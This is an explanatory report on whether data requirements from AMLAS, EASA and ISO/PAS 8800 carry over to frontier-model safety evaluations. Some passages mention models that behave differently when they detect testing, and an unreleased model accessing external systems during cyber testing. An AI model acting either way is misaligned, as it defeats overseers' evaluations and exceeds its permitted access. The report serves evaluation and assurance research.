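# Applying Aviation and Automotive Data Requirements for Machine Learning to Frontier Model Evaluations

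## Why ask aviation and car standards about tests of frontier models?

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Before releasing one, its developer runs it through evaluation suites. An evaluation suite is a set of test items and a method for running and grading them. Each test item is a prompt, task or scenario with its grading rule. Some suites measure how well the model does useful work such as programming. Others provide evidence about its safety, which developers cite when deciding whether to release the model and under what restrictions.

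That practice rests on the inference that a model that did well on the test set will be safe in use. Engineers who put machine learning into aircraft and cars make the same inference, and they have written down what test data must be like before a good score counts as safety evidence. Their main documents are AMLAS, a methodology from the University of York; the guidance of the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA); and ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for road vehicles. These documents are mostly meant for narrow systems, such as software that recognises road signs. It is unclear how far their requirements make sense for a model that writes software, answers medical questions and works for hours as an agent.

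### From a test score to a safety claim

A machine-learning component is a part of a larger system, and it learns its behaviour from data instead of following rules written by a programmer. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) uses the road-sign detector of a self-driving car as its running example. A camera sends the detector video frames, each containing over six million numbers in standard HD. The detector draws a box around every object it finds, then labels the contents of each box, for example as "stop sign".

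To build it, developers collect pairs (x, y), where x is an image and y is its correct label, and assume that some unknown function f maps x to y. They then train a model h to approximate f, using an algorithm that adjusts the model's parameters step by step to reduce a measure of the difference between h and f. They test h on pairs that weren't used in training, because a detector is only useful if it works on streets that weren't in its training data.

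The detector could label 99% of 10,000 test images correctly and still miss most stop signs in heavy rain. Suppose 50 of the images show such signs and the detector misses 40 of them, while its other 60 errors fall among the remaining 9,950 images. The 40 misses lower the score by only 0.4 percentage points. In a wet city where rainy stop signs make up 5% of the signs the car meets, the expected error rate is 0.05 × 80% + 0.95 × 0.6%, or about 4.6%, and nearly nine in ten errors are stop signs missed in the rain.

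In general, let condition k make up a share p<sub>k</sub> of the test set and a share q<sub>k</sub> of real driving, and let e<sub>k</sub> be the detector's error rate in that condition. The test measures an error rate of Σ p<sub>k</sub>e<sub>k</sub>, while the error rate in real driving is Σ q<sub>k</sub>e<sub>k</sub>. The two are guaranteed to be equal only if the shares match or the detector does equally well in every condition, and the 99% figure alone isn't enough to tell whether either is true.

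Even the right error rate would not show that a detector is safe, because some errors are more dangerous than others. Paterson and colleagues point out that if the detector misses a stop sign, the car may enter a junction at speed. If it reads a sign correctly but puts it in the wrong place, the car may brake hard on a motorway for a sign that applies only to the exit. Confusing a 30 mph sign with a 60 mph sign is also dangerous, but misreading a parking sign usually is not. They therefore separate claims about safety from claims about performance. A safety claim holds only for a particular system in a particular environment with particular hazards.

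The 99% could be misleading in other ways. Some of the labels may be wrong. The test images may come from the same drives as the training images, so the detector has effectively seen them before. And 50 rainy stop signs is a small sample for showing that misses are rare. Engineers address such problems by writing data requirements, which are checkable statements of what a data set must contain or be like, each derived from a safety requirement. For example, the detector's test set might have to include 2,000 stop signs photographed in rain, on roads that don't appear in the training images.

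Data carry this much weight because, as Paterson and colleagues observe, representative data sets take the place of the detailed written specification that engineers can check ordinary software against. A condition missing from the data is therefore one that nobody has specified. Similarly, in a paper for a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation directors, EASA (2026) told national authorities that they cannot separate a model's behaviour from the data and learning process behind it.

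The test result then goes into a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Regulations and standards already require safety cases for nuclear plants, medical devices and air-traffic control. The writer starts from a top claim ("the car handles road signs safely in this city") and breaks it into smaller claims until each one rests on evidence, stating the assumptions along the way. A test score is one piece of that evidence, and whether it supports its claim depends on the data.

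Researchers have begun to apply the idea to frontier models. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) equates "safe enough" with posing no unacceptable risk, and applies the phrase to decisions to develop a model as well as to deploy it. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) still describes the debate as nascent. Ibrahim Habli also co-wrote AMLAS, so the two literatures share at least one author.

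### Tests that a model passes by failing

A road-sign detector passes its test by detecting signs correctly, whereas a frontier model passes many safety evaluations by not completing the task it is given. This difference affects nearly every data requirement.

An inability claim is the claim that a model is safe because it cannot do a dangerous thing. A developer supports this claim by giving the model dangerous tasks, such as breaking into a practice computer network, and showing that it fails. A propensity claim is the claim that a model is safe because it does not do a harmful thing that it could do. A developer supports this claim by giving the model an opportunity to misbehave and showing that it does not take it.

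Errors in a test can lead developers to reject a good detector, but in a frontier model evaluation they can make a dangerous model look safe. If 30% of the detector's test labels are wrong, a good detector scores around 70%. Its developers then look into the problem or hold back a component that was fine, which wastes money but hurts nobody. A frontier model developer might treat any score under 20 on a suite of 100 hacking tasks as proof of inability. Suppose a model could solve 25 of the tasks if they all worked, but 30 are broken because a file is missing or the answer key is wrong. If the broken tasks are spread evenly between those the model could solve and those it couldn't, it solves only 17 or 18 and passes.

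Other faults swap direction too:

| Fault in the test | Usual effect for a road-sign detector | Usual effect for an inability claim |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong answer keys or broken tasks | Looks less safe than it is | Looks safer than it is |
| Test items were in the training data | Looks safer than it is | Looks more dangerous than it is |
| Items are easier than real use | Looks safer than it is | Looks more dangerous than it is |
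| Items are harder than real use | Looks less safe than it is | Looks safer than it is |

So a rule that an aviation engineer wrote to keep scores from coming out too high may guard against the less worrying error in an inability test. Scores that come out too low need more attention here than they get in component testing. Preventing them depends partly on something separate from the data, which is elicitation, the effort testers make to get the model to show the most it can do. A model may fail a task because it lacks the ability, or because the testers gave it poor tools, a clumsy prompt or too little time.

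Testing propensity claims is closer to component testing, because the model passes by behaving well. But a frontier model may be able to tell that it is being tested (evaluation awareness) and may then behave differently from how it would in use. Engineers writing about road-sign detectors had no reason to worry about this, because a detector processes a test photograph and a street scene in the same way.

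Inability claims also stop being true as models improve. In *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026), OpenAI announced that its Astra model met the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, the first model it had placed at that level. By OpenAI's definition, such a model, given suitable tools and access, can find previously unknown security holes and develop attacks on them, even in many well-defended systems and without step-by-step human direction. Nobody can argue that such a model is safe because it lacks cybersecurity capabilities, so the safety case in that field has to rest on safeguards and propensity claims.

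### The three documents and their legal force

**AMLAS** (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) is guidance for machine-learning components in autonomous systems, mainly those that learn from labelled examples before they go into service. It has no legal force of its own. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) set out the first version at the University of York, and the 2025 journal article gives a later account of the six stages of AMLAS, which run from safety requirements to deployment.

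**EASA's guidance** covers AI in aviation, from aids for pilots and air-traffic controllers to more automated systems. It introduces learning assurance, EASA's term for planned activities that give confidence in a component whose behaviour comes from data. EASA issued the second version of its AI concept paper in March 2024 and a proposed third version on 3 June 2026. Both versions are guidance, but EASA took a step towards binding rules on 10 November 2025 with Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, which set out detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness in response to the EU's AI Act. EASA still described these specifications as a proposal in its September 2026 conference paper.

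**ISO/PAS 8800**, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (first edition, 2024), comes from a road-vehicles subcommittee of the International Organization for Standardization. The document covers AI in the safety-related functions of vehicles and extends two older car-safety standards, ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. Compliance is voluntary unless a regulator or customer requires it. The document is not restricted to particular AI methods. The subcommittee considered the field too varied and fast-moving for detailed requirements that would fit every system, so it concentrated on principles that each project can use to build its own safety argument.

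None of the three documents binds developers of frontier models, and Paterson and colleagues note that they are mainly concerned with traditional components, not large language models. The documents are still worth consulting because frontier developers now draw the same inference from test data, and much depends on it.

### Release decisions, safety cases and auditors

OpenAI's *updating our preparedness framework* describes two kinds of report that inform its release decisions: one on whether a model has crossed a capability threshold that poses risks, and another on how well the safeguards work. An internal group reviews both, judges the remaining risk, and advises the company's leaders on whether the model is safe enough to deploy. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) accordingly groups evaluations by the threshold they inform, with separate groups for biology, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement.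 A flawed suite in one of those groups could therefore change a release decision.

These arrangements are changing. In August 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model accessed external systems during internal cyber testing. OpenAI paused its largest planned reinforcement-learning run (training by trial and reward) and began rewriting its safety rules, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

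Soon afterwards, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September 2026, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. OpenAI said this documentation would ideally amount to a safety case of the kind used in other safety-critical industries, which it called an "aspirational north star". It doubted that safety cases for AI could easily match the rigour of those in aviation or nuclear power, because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of capability. According to *Managing frontier AI risk*, dated 18 November, OpenAI had introduced safety cases and required a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and again before public release. The September document gives reason to expect that these safety cases will be less rigorous than those in aviation.

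On 16 November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four outside organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would independently evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring systems.

On 3 December the White House published dates for commitments that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had made in a September accord. According to the Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, each company has until 31 December 2026 to set up an internal team to oversee the safety of its models, engage an outside auditor for the same purpose, and announce a process for putting internal controls in place. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies will aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by the same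 date.

*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reported that the pledges are voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline to finish. None of the five commitments it lists includes a standard for judging a company's test data. The controls are supposed to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", which is largely a propensity claim. To judge whether a company's evaluations support that claim, an auditor will need some account of what good test data look like, and the aviation and car documents are among the few such accounts that engineers have worked out in detail.

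### When a requirement carries over

A requirement that makes sense for a road-sign detector may be pointless for a frontier model, or impossible to meet or check. A requirement carries over only if it meets three conditions.

1. **Someone can state it for an evaluation suite.** A rule about the height of the camera above the road has no counterpart in a set of written prompts. A rule that the data must cover every listed operating condition might have one, provided that somebody can list the conditions.
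2. **Someone can check it.** A developer could require that test items resemble what users will ask of the model two years from now. The sentence is clear enough, but no one can compare the items with requests that do not exist yet. It also matters who is able to check, because an outside auditor may lack access to records that the developer holds.
3. **Failing it would weaken the safety claim.** A suite whose files follow three different naming schemes is untidy, and its results mean the same as before. Here the kind of claim makes a difference. Suppose a suite has far more easy hacking tasks than hard ones. That imbalance can ruin an average score, yet if the model solves even one of the hardest tasks, the claim that it cannot do such things is already false.

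## How does AMLAS get from a hazard to a requirement on data?

In AMLAS, safety engineers begin with a hazard, such as a car entering a junction at speed because its detector missed the stop sign. They turn the hazard into a safety requirement that limits how often the detector may miss a sign, and machine-learning developers restate that limit as a score the model must reach. The team sets the data requirements only after these steps, by deciding which photographs it needs. If the team records every step, a reader can follow the link from the hazard through the safety requirement and the data requirement to a particular test image and its result, which safety engineers call traceability.

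Paterson and colleagues work through these steps for a stop-sign detector. Their numbers are illustrative, but the example is detailed enough to check.

### Six stages and their argument patterns

The stages follow the life of a component:

1. Scoping: engineers describe the component, the system around it and its environment, and decide which of the system's safety requirements apply to it.
2. Safety requirements for the model: developers restate those requirements in terms that they can measure on a model.
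3. Data management: the team specifies the data it needs, collects them and checks them.
4. Model learning: developers train many candidate models, test them and choose one.
5. Verification: testers try the chosen model on data that its developers have not seen.
6. Deployment: engineers install the model in the vehicle, test it there and monitor it in use.

A bad result at any stage can send the team back to an earlier one. The team ends each stage by filling in an argument pattern, a template for one part of the safety case. The pattern is a diagram of claims and evidence, with blanks for the project's details. The top claim of the scoping pattern is that the component meets its safety requirements in the defined environment. This claim depends on the assumption that the engineers who analysed the whole vehicle identified the right requirements. A hazard they overlooked may therefore never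 influence the data, although the 2021 guidance by Hawkins and colleagues requires developers to analyse the model's outputs for new kinds of failure and report them back.

### From a missed sign to a score

How many missed signs are acceptable? Paterson and colleagues suggest a comparison with a careful and competent human driver, which gives a permissible number of misses per 1,000 miles. From the number of stop signs on such a journey, engineers can work out an acceptable probability of missing any one of them. They also need to know how far away the car must notice a sign to brake comfortably, and how many video frames the decision software needs before it acts. The example ends up with three safety requirements for the detector:

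- SR1: it must detect any stop sign on the car's path, in the correct location, in 95% of the frames in which a sign is within 80 metres.
- SR2: in each frame, the probability of reporting a stop sign that does not exist must be below 1%.
- SR3: it must place stop signs within 1.2 metres of their true position.

Suppose the car approaches a sign at 15 metres per second and its camera takes 30 frames a second. It covers the last 80 metres in a little over five seconds, or 160 frames, so SR1 allows it to miss the sign in eight of them. Those misses are harmless if the decision software combines many frames. The software also has to ignore isolated false alarms, because an error rate just under 1% produces one every three or four seconds.

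However, SR1 is safe only if the 95% applies to each sign separately, so that the car always gets about 150 good frames. If it applies to all frames pooled together, a detector could miss one sign in twenty completely and still pass.

In stage 2, developers translate these requirements into measurements on the model. *Specifying Safety Requirements for Machine Learning Components in Autonomous Systems* (Hawkins and Shahbeigi, 2025) warns that traditional approaches to safety requirements may not suit machine learning. AMLAS calls for at least one requirement on performance and one on robustness, meaning the model keeps working when its inputs differ somewhat from the training data. Experts then review the requirements, or engineers simulate a system that meets them and check whether it behaves safely.

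For performance, Paterson and colleagues use a standard score called mean average precision (mAP). Zouzou, Andéol and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP*, explain how to calculate it for software that finds runways in aerial images. The calculation starts by comparing each box that the detector draws with the true box:

IoU = area where the boxes overlap / total area that they cover

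IoU stands for intersection over union. Two boxes of equal size, with one shifted sideways by a third of its width, have an IoU of 0.5. A detection counts as correct if its label is right and its IoU exceeds a chosen threshold, often 0.5. Two ratios follow:

precision = correct detections / all detections

recall = correct detections / all real objects

The detector also gives each box a confidence score. If developers accept only the most confident boxes, precision is usually high and recall low. Accepting more boxes raises recall but tends to lower precision. Average precision is the area under the precision-recall curve and ranges from 0 to 1. Mean average precision (mAP) is the mean of this value over all object classes, so the two are equal when stop signs are the only class.

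The performance requirement, MLR1, is that the mAP for stop signs be at least 0.90. It does not specify an IoU threshold, so the number is hard to interpret. A detector can also meet MLR1 and still violate SR1. For example, a detector that finds the stop sign in 90% of frames and never raises a false alarm has a precision of 1 up to a recall of 0.9. The rest of the precision-recall curve adds nothing, so the detector scores 0.90 and passes. But it misses the sign in 10% of frames, twice as many as SR1 allows.

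Paterson and colleagues require developers to justify the threshold by showing that the model satisfies SR1 to SR3. For SR3, they propose calculating real distances from the development images and showing that a box with too low an IoU is also more than 1.2 metres out. The safety case must also show the converse, that a box more than 1.2 metres out has too low an IoU, so that no such box counts as correct. Paterson and colleagues also acknowledge that a single number is rarely enough to define safe performance, so a real project would probably set separate limits on missed signs, false alarms and position.

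Another problem with mAP is that it treats all missed objects of a class alike. *EPSM* (Gamerdinger, Teufel and colleagues, 2025) compares a pedestrian crossing in front of the car with a vehicle 50 metres behind it and driving away. Missing the pedestrian could be fatal, but missing the vehicle makes no difference. The paper introduces a score that weights each miss by how urgent and severe the resulting collision would be. On a data set of simulated accidents, the score identified dangerous errors that the usual metrics did not reveal.

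### The conditions the detector must cope with

The robustness requirement, MLR2, is that the detector reach the same mAP across a range of conditions. Experts on the operating environment choose the features and their levels:

| Feature | Levels | Number |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rain | none, low, medium, high | 4 |
| Fog | none, low, medium, high | 4 |
| Angle of glare | none, 0, 30, 60 | 4 |
| Ambient light | normal, bright, dark | 3 |
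| Obscuration of the sign | none, 10%, 50% | 3 |
| Damage to the sign | none, minor, severe | 3 |

If testers start from a clear day and change one feature at a time, they have 16 conditions to test. If they combine the features freely, they have 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 for a single kind of sign. The combinations matter because a detector that works in fog and on half-hidden signs separately may still fail on a half-hidden sign in fog.

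The table is only as good as the description of the environment it is based on. For self-driving cars, engineers often write this description as an operational design domain (ODD), the declared range of conditions in which a component should work. Paterson and colleagues note that researchers are still studying how to show that an ODD is complete. If the ODD leaves out snow, the table will too, and so will the data.

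### Four properties and five data requirements

The data requirements in stage 3 must address relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance. Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson (2019), in *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle*, had already identified these four properties in a survey of research on machine learning. AMLAS uses them as follows:

- Relevance is how well the data match the environment and the system in which the component will work.
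- Completeness is how far the data cover the dimensions along which that environment varies, such as the features in the table.
- Accuracy is how correctly the samples and their labels reflect reality.
- Balance is how the samples are spread over classes (kinds of sign) or over features such as weather.

Ashmore and colleagues distinguish balance, which concerns only the data set itself, from completeness, which concerns how the data set compares with the outside world. A thousand photographs of each road sign, all taken on sunny days, would be balanced across signs but badly incomplete.

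Two medical examples in the 2021 guidance show how the accuracy and balance of data affect a model. In one study, a model that diagnosed eye disease made 30% fewer errors after researchers replaced labels decided by a vote of three specialists with labels the same specialists agreed on through discussion. In another, DeepMind built a model to detect acute kidney failure using data in which 93.6% of the patients were men. Even with plenty of examples of kidney failure, the model might have worked poorly for women.

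For the stop-sign detector, Paterson and colleagues write five data requirements and describe how a team might meet each one:

| Requirement | Property | How the team meets it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DR1: images are sufficiently representative of those from the car's own camera | Relevance | The camera differs, but its performance is comparable and its resolution identical |
| DR2: all signs in the images are signs that exist on UK roads | Relevance | The photographs come from Germany, so the team removes those with irrelevant signs |
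| DR3: each box contains the entire stop sign, even if something hides part of it | Accuracy | Trained staff draw the boxes, and the team checks a random sample |
| DR4: every sign in the Highway Code has an equal number of samples | Balance | The team merges rare wildlife signs into one class and discards surplus speed-limit signs |
| DR5: samples represent each viable combination of features in the table | Completeness | The team adds synthetic images because it has too few with heavy rain |

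DR2 is an example of a requirement that a team can meet without achieving its purpose. After the team removes the irrelevant signs, the remaining photographs still show German roads, where traffic drives on the right and most signs stand on that side. For DR4, the team gets equal numbers of pictures per class partly by redefining what counts as a class. It is also hard to see why the safety of a stop-sign detector should depend on having as many pictures of cattle warnings as of stop signs.

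DR5 requires by far the most data. It covers only "viable" combinations, which excludes some of the 1,728, since there is little sun glare in the dark, but many remain. The 2021 guidance gives the example of a system that sorts road signs into 43 classes at seven times of day, in seven kinds of weather and with eight levels of obscuration. That makes 43 × 7 × 7 × 8 = 16,856 combinations. This example treats rain and fog as alternatives, so no image has both, whereas the newer table lets them occur together. With the newer table, 43 classes would give 74,304 combinations. The total depends heavily on how finely the experts divide the conditions, and Hawkins and colleagues expect a team that divides a continuous quantity into levels to justify its choice.

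Even these totals omit some inputs. Ashmore and colleagues distinguish ordinary operating conditions from inputs caused by faults elsewhere in the system and inputs designed by an attacker. For example, a fly on the camera lens is an ordinary condition, while a cracked lens is a fault. The six features in the table describe the road scene, so the 1,728 combinations don't include a cracked lens.

Hawkins and colleagues admit that completeness "is not possible" for most practical systems, so they ask for a systematic search for gaps. For example, a team might find that its data includes no 40 mph sign half hidden in light rain in the early morning. The team then has to explain why that gap doesn't undermine the safety of the system.

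### Three documents about the data

A team that claims its data are good enough is claiming both that it asked for the right data and that it got what it asked for. AMLAS separates the evidence for these two claims.

The team writes a data requirements justification report to support the claim that it asked for the right data. It explains, usually using expert review and statistical analysis, why data that meet DR1 to DR5 make it possible to build a model that meets MLR1 and MLR2. Hawkins and colleagues accept that data alone can never guarantee a safe model.

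In the data generation log, the team records how it collected samples, prepared them (including labelling) and added artificial ones, with reasons for each decision. If the team reuses an old data set or photographs from a similar vehicle, it explains in the log why they are still valid. If it uses a simulator, it records the settings so that others can reproduce the data.

The validation results show whether the finished data meet the requirements for each property. The team has to justify any shortfall. For instance, nobody can safely photograph a small child running in front of a fast car, so the team would have to explain what it used instead. In the argument pattern, the justification report and the validation results support the two claims, and the log provides the context for judging them.

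### Why developers must not see the verification data

In stage 3, the team prepares three separate data sets. Development data are for building models and include what machine-learning engineers call training and validation data. Internal test data are for choosing among the candidate models. Verification data stay hidden from the developers and are used only once the developers judge the model fit for release.

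Internal test data are not enough, even though developers are not allowed to train on them either, because developers see the results and act on them. If they compare 50 candidates and pick the one with the highest score, part of its lead is probably luck, and its score will be a little too high.

Hawkins and colleagues give another reason to keep verification data secret from developers. The people who collect this data try to break the model by looking for realistic ways it might fail. For example, one image might show a stop sign in fog with a branch across it. A developer who knew about that image could find a model that handles it correctly but fails on most other foggy, half-hidden signs. The image could then no longer be used to test whether the detector handles such signs in general.

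For this reason the testers keep a verification log, which includes how they kept the verification data hidden from the developers. The more critical the model is, the more separate verification should be from development. For a medical model, it might be enough to take verification data from other hospitals, or the developer might need a separate team or organisation to do the testing.

Keeping the verification data hidden from developers conflicts with the feedback between stages. When a model fails verification, Paterson and colleagues suggest analysing the conditions in which it failed, then collecting more data for those conditions. This is sensible, but it also reveals something about the hidden data. After a few rounds, the team would need fresh verification data for a pass to mean as much as it did at first.

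### Should verification data be balanced and complete?

Paterson and colleagues say that verification data must be accurate and relevant but need not be balanced or complete. They say it should be challenging, and will tend to contain more realistic cases that are hard for the system. For the stop-sign detector, they add images at the extremes of each feature, and images with combinations of features that are hard for human drivers or for earlier self-driving cars, such as an obscured sign in fog and low light. Ashmore and colleagues had also allowed the verification set to contain samples that would be inappropriate for training.

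The advice on hard cases is difficult to reconcile with the data argument pattern in the same 2025 article. The pattern's claim that the data are sufficient covers the development, internal test and verification sets, and it rests on the data meeting the requirements for relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance. The 2021 guidance is more explicit, requiring the team to demonstrate that all three sets satisfy the data requirements. It also requires verification evidence to show coverage of the dimensions of variability and combinations of them. A team that followed the advice on hard cases and then applied the pattern literally would have to claim that a deliberately unbalanced set meets DR4.

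The two demands serve different purposes. A model needs a broad and even set of examples to learn from, because it may do badly on whatever is rare in its development data. Testers want to find failures, and they would learn little from a thousand easy photographs of signs in sunshine.

Testers can probably relax balance if they report results separately for each condition, because they can then reweight the error rates to match real driving. Suppose fog makes up 40% of the verification images but only 2% of real driving, and the detector misses signs in 10% of foggy frames and 2% of the others. The overall miss rate on the verification data is 5.2%, which is too high for SR1. Reweighting to match real driving lowers it to about 2.2%, well within the limit. If the set contains no fog at all, testers have no error rate for fog and can't make this correction, so they have less room to relax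 completeness.

A sensible reading is that a team should write separate data requirements for its verification data. The wording of the 2021 guidance permits this. It defines completeness requirements in terms of development data, and balance requirements in terms of the "required distribution" of samples, which a team could skew on purpose. For the stop-sign detector, DR1 to DR3 would apply to all three data sets. The verification set would deliberately contain more samples from difficult conditions, rather than the equal numbers in DR4. It would cover every level of every feature and the combinations that experts expect to be hardest, rather than every viable combination as in DR5, and the team would list and justify the remaining gaps. The team could then complete the argument pattern without making a false claim.

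Evidence other than testing can also help with the gaps. Paterson and colleagues suggest DeepCert, a tool that combines a mathematical model of fog with the detector's neural network to find how much fog the detector can tolerate. In their illustrative graph, the mAP falls below 0.90 once the fog passes level 0.5. If normal driving never involves fog that thick, the team can argue that the detector is robust to fog. DeepCert can also prove that fog below a given level won't change the classification of any sample in the verification set. However, the proof covers only those samples, and methods of this kind do not yet scale to many networks used in industry.

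### Why these four properties?

Paterson and colleagues list among their open questions how the four properties "could be justified from a safety perspective". The properties came from a survey of machine-learning research, not from an analysis of how stop-sign detectors cause crashes. There are good general reasons to want accurate labels or varied weather, but there is no way to calculate, say, how many more stop signs a car will miss if 2% of the boxes are wrong instead of 1%. Ashmore and colleagues had already listed part of this problem, the effect of uneven features on a model's performance, as an open challenge in 2019.

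Without such a calculation, the acceptable limits in a data requirement depend largely on expert judgement. The argument pattern does at least require the team to justify the types of data requirement it has chosen. The team could therefore add a fifth property, or argue that one of the four does not matter for its safety claim.

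## What do EASA and ISO/PAS 8800 require of data?

AMLAS requires each team to set its own data requirements and justify them. EASA, which approves aircraft and air-traffic equipment, is more specific. It lists numbered objectives, many of them about data, and expects more evidence when a failure would have worse consequences. ISO/PAS 8800 adds a safety analysis of the data set, in which engineers look for defects and work out what accidents each one could cause.

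### Why aviation needed learning assurance

Aviation engineers normally break the requirements for a system into smaller ones until they can trace each line of code to a requirement. They can then check in both directions, for requirements that no code implements and for code without a requirement, which may do something nobody asked for.

Engineers can't trace a requirement to specific parameters in a neural network. They might require a camera system to find the runway from three kilometres away, but they can't point to the parameters that make it do so, because the training algorithm adjusted millions of them together. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation by the aviation standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE, describes the low-level design that the machine develops as "not directly traceable to functional needs".

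EASA kept the old methods for the system as a whole and introduced learning assurance for the parts built with machine learning. Developers have to show that they have found and corrected enough errors in the learning process for the component to perform as specified, handle new inputs and keep working in difficult conditions. Much of the evidence concerns the data, because nobody can review the parameters one by one.

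### The W-shaped process

Engineers often draw conventional development as a V, which runs down from the requirements to the detailed design and back up through tests to the finished system. EASA turned the V into a W for components that learn, because developers verify the model twice: after training, and again after converting it into software for the aircraft's computer. For a runway detector, the steps are:

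1. Requirements: the team states what the detector must do, in which conditions, and what its data must be like.
2. Data management: the team collects, labels and prepares images, then divides them into three sets.
3. Learning process management: before training, developers choose the kind of model, the learning algorithm and the performance they expect.
4. Training: developers train models on one data set and compare them on a second.
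5. Learning process verification: the team tests the chosen model on the third set.
6. Implementation: engineers convert the model so that it runs on the aircraft's computer.
7. Inference model verification: the team repeats the tests on the converted model and explains any differences.
8. Verification of verification: the team checks that its data and tests were themselves adequate.
9. Requirements verification: engineers test the detector as part of the complete system.

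EASA calls the three sets training, validation and test data. Its test data correspond to verification data in AMLAS. Its validation data serve the same purpose as AMLAS's internal test data, since developers use them to choose between models.

If the detector fails at step 5, the team may collect more images or change the training. EASA warns that this can invalidate the verification data, in which case the team needs a new set. Reusing the same data at step 7 is less of a problem, because the team is only checking that the conversion did not change the model's behaviour.

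The process assumes that the model stays fixed once EASA has approved it. EASA does not currently accept models that continue to learn in service.

### Two descriptions of the operating conditions

EASA asks for two descriptions of operating conditions. The operational domain (OD) covers the whole system and includes weather, geography and operating limits. The operational design domain (ODD) covers only the learned component, in more detail. For a runway detector, it might add image brightness and camera blur caused by vibration. Under objective DA-03, the applicant (the company seeking approval) defines the ODD parameters and traces them to any corresponding parameters in the OD.

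The two can have different ranges. If the detector works badly in snow, the team can leave snow out of the ODD even though the aircraft flies in it. The system then needs a way to identify snow and stop relying on the detector, so EASA asks for requirements on monitoring the ODD in operation.

Parameters can also depend on each other. An aircraft on a standard three-degree approach is about 160 metres above the runway when three kilometres away and about 50 metres above it when one kilometre away. The team does not need images taken one kilometre away at a height of 160 metres unless the ODD includes such steep approaches. Stating these links reduces the number of combinations the data must cover.

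### EASA's data objectives

The current objectives are in Issue 2 of EASA's concept paper. These are the ones that matter most for data:

| Objective | What the applicant should do |
| --- | --- |
| DA-04 | Write requirements for all the data, including their relevance, origin, labelling, accuracy, completeness, representativeness and independence |
| DM-01 | Identify sources and collect data that fit the ODD and the data requirements |
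| DM-02 | Make sure that the labels meet the requirements |
| DM-03 to DM-05 | Define and document how it cleans and transforms the data |
| DM-06 | Divide the data into three separate sets |
| DM-07 | Verify the data against the requirements throughout the process |
| LM-04 and LM-14 | Calculate how much worse the model could do in use than in development, then check the result on verification data |
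| DM-08 | Confirm at the end that the ODD and all three data sets were appropriate |
| LM-16 | Confirm that the tests of the trained model are complete |

The guidance on DA-04 includes two properties that are not among AMLAS's four. Integrity is the assurance that nothing has corrupted the data in storage or transmission. Timeliness is confidence that the data apply to the period in which the component will be in use. For example, perfectly labeled photographs of a runway might be out of date because the airport has since repainted its markings.

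To keep the datasets independent, the guidance on DM-07 says that verification data should share no data point with the training or validation data. Taken literally, this is a weak test, because two video frames taken a thirtieth of a second apart are different data points, yet a detector trained on one has practically seen the other. EASA also wants samples to be drawn independently, which should rule out putting one of these frames in the training set and the other in the verification set. The simplest way to comply is to keep all images from one flight in the same set.

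A company may buy a finished model instead of training one. EASA then drops DM-06, because the company needs only verification data, but the requirements on the quality of those data still apply. If the supplier's documents do not show that the model meets the learning objectives, the company must do so. The company must also identify the functions it does not need and prepare to deactivate them. An outside organisation that evaluates a frontier model is in a similar position, since it has a finished model and must supply the test data itself.

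### Measuring completeness and representativeness

Completeness means that the data include every condition in the ODD. EASA suggests dividing the ODD into boxes, one for each combination of parameter ranges, and counting the samples in each box. The features in the stop-sign example would give 1,728 boxes.

Representativeness is about proportions. Suppose 30% of landings happen at night, but only 240 of 1,000 verification images show night landings. A standard check, the chi-square test, compares the actual counts with the expected ones:

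χ² = (760 − 700)² / 700 + (240 − 300)² / 300 ≈ 17.1

Random sampling would produce a mismatch this large less than once in 20,000 tries, so the team should conclude that its images do not represent real landings. Such tests work for simple quantities like the time of day, but they may be too shallow for images, because nobody can list every background that might appear behind a runway. EASA therefore also describes a "distribution discriminator", a function that estimates the probability that a data set comes from the right distribution. The team checks the function on some data sets that come from that distribution and some that don't.

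Completeness and representativeness can conflict. Suppose fog, a partly hidden sign and darkness occur in 2%, 5% and 10% of driving, independently of each other. A representative set of 50,000 images would include about five with all three, too few to measure an error rate. Adding more of these images would make the set more complete but less representative. EASA still wants both properties in each of the three data sets.

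Under separate objectives, the team measures ordinary performance on the verification data (LM-09) and tests robustness (LM-13) with cases at the edges of the ODD, inputs from outside it and inputs designed to fool the model. The team can report these results separately, so the hard cases need not distort the estimate of ordinary performance.

LM-16 requires the evaluation of the model's performance to cover at least all pairs of ODD parameters. If that means every pair of levels, the six features of the stop-sign example have 183 pairs, compared with 1,728 full combinations. One image covers 15 pairs, so a few dozen well-chosen images could cover them all. But a set that covers every pair can still miss a combination of three conditions, such as a half-hidden sign in fog and low light.

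EASA commissioned a two-year research project, MLEAP, to find better methods. Airbus Protect, the testing laboratory LNE and the company Numalis carried it out, using data on air-traffic speech, aircraft damage and collision avoidance. The methods included:

- Principal component analysis, which reduces each sample to two or three numbers so that engineers can plot the data and look for empty areas.
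- Entropy-based analysis, which looks for regions so complex that the data set probably contains too few samples of them.
- Sample-wise similarity analysis, which compares the samples in one data set with those in another, such as training and verification data.

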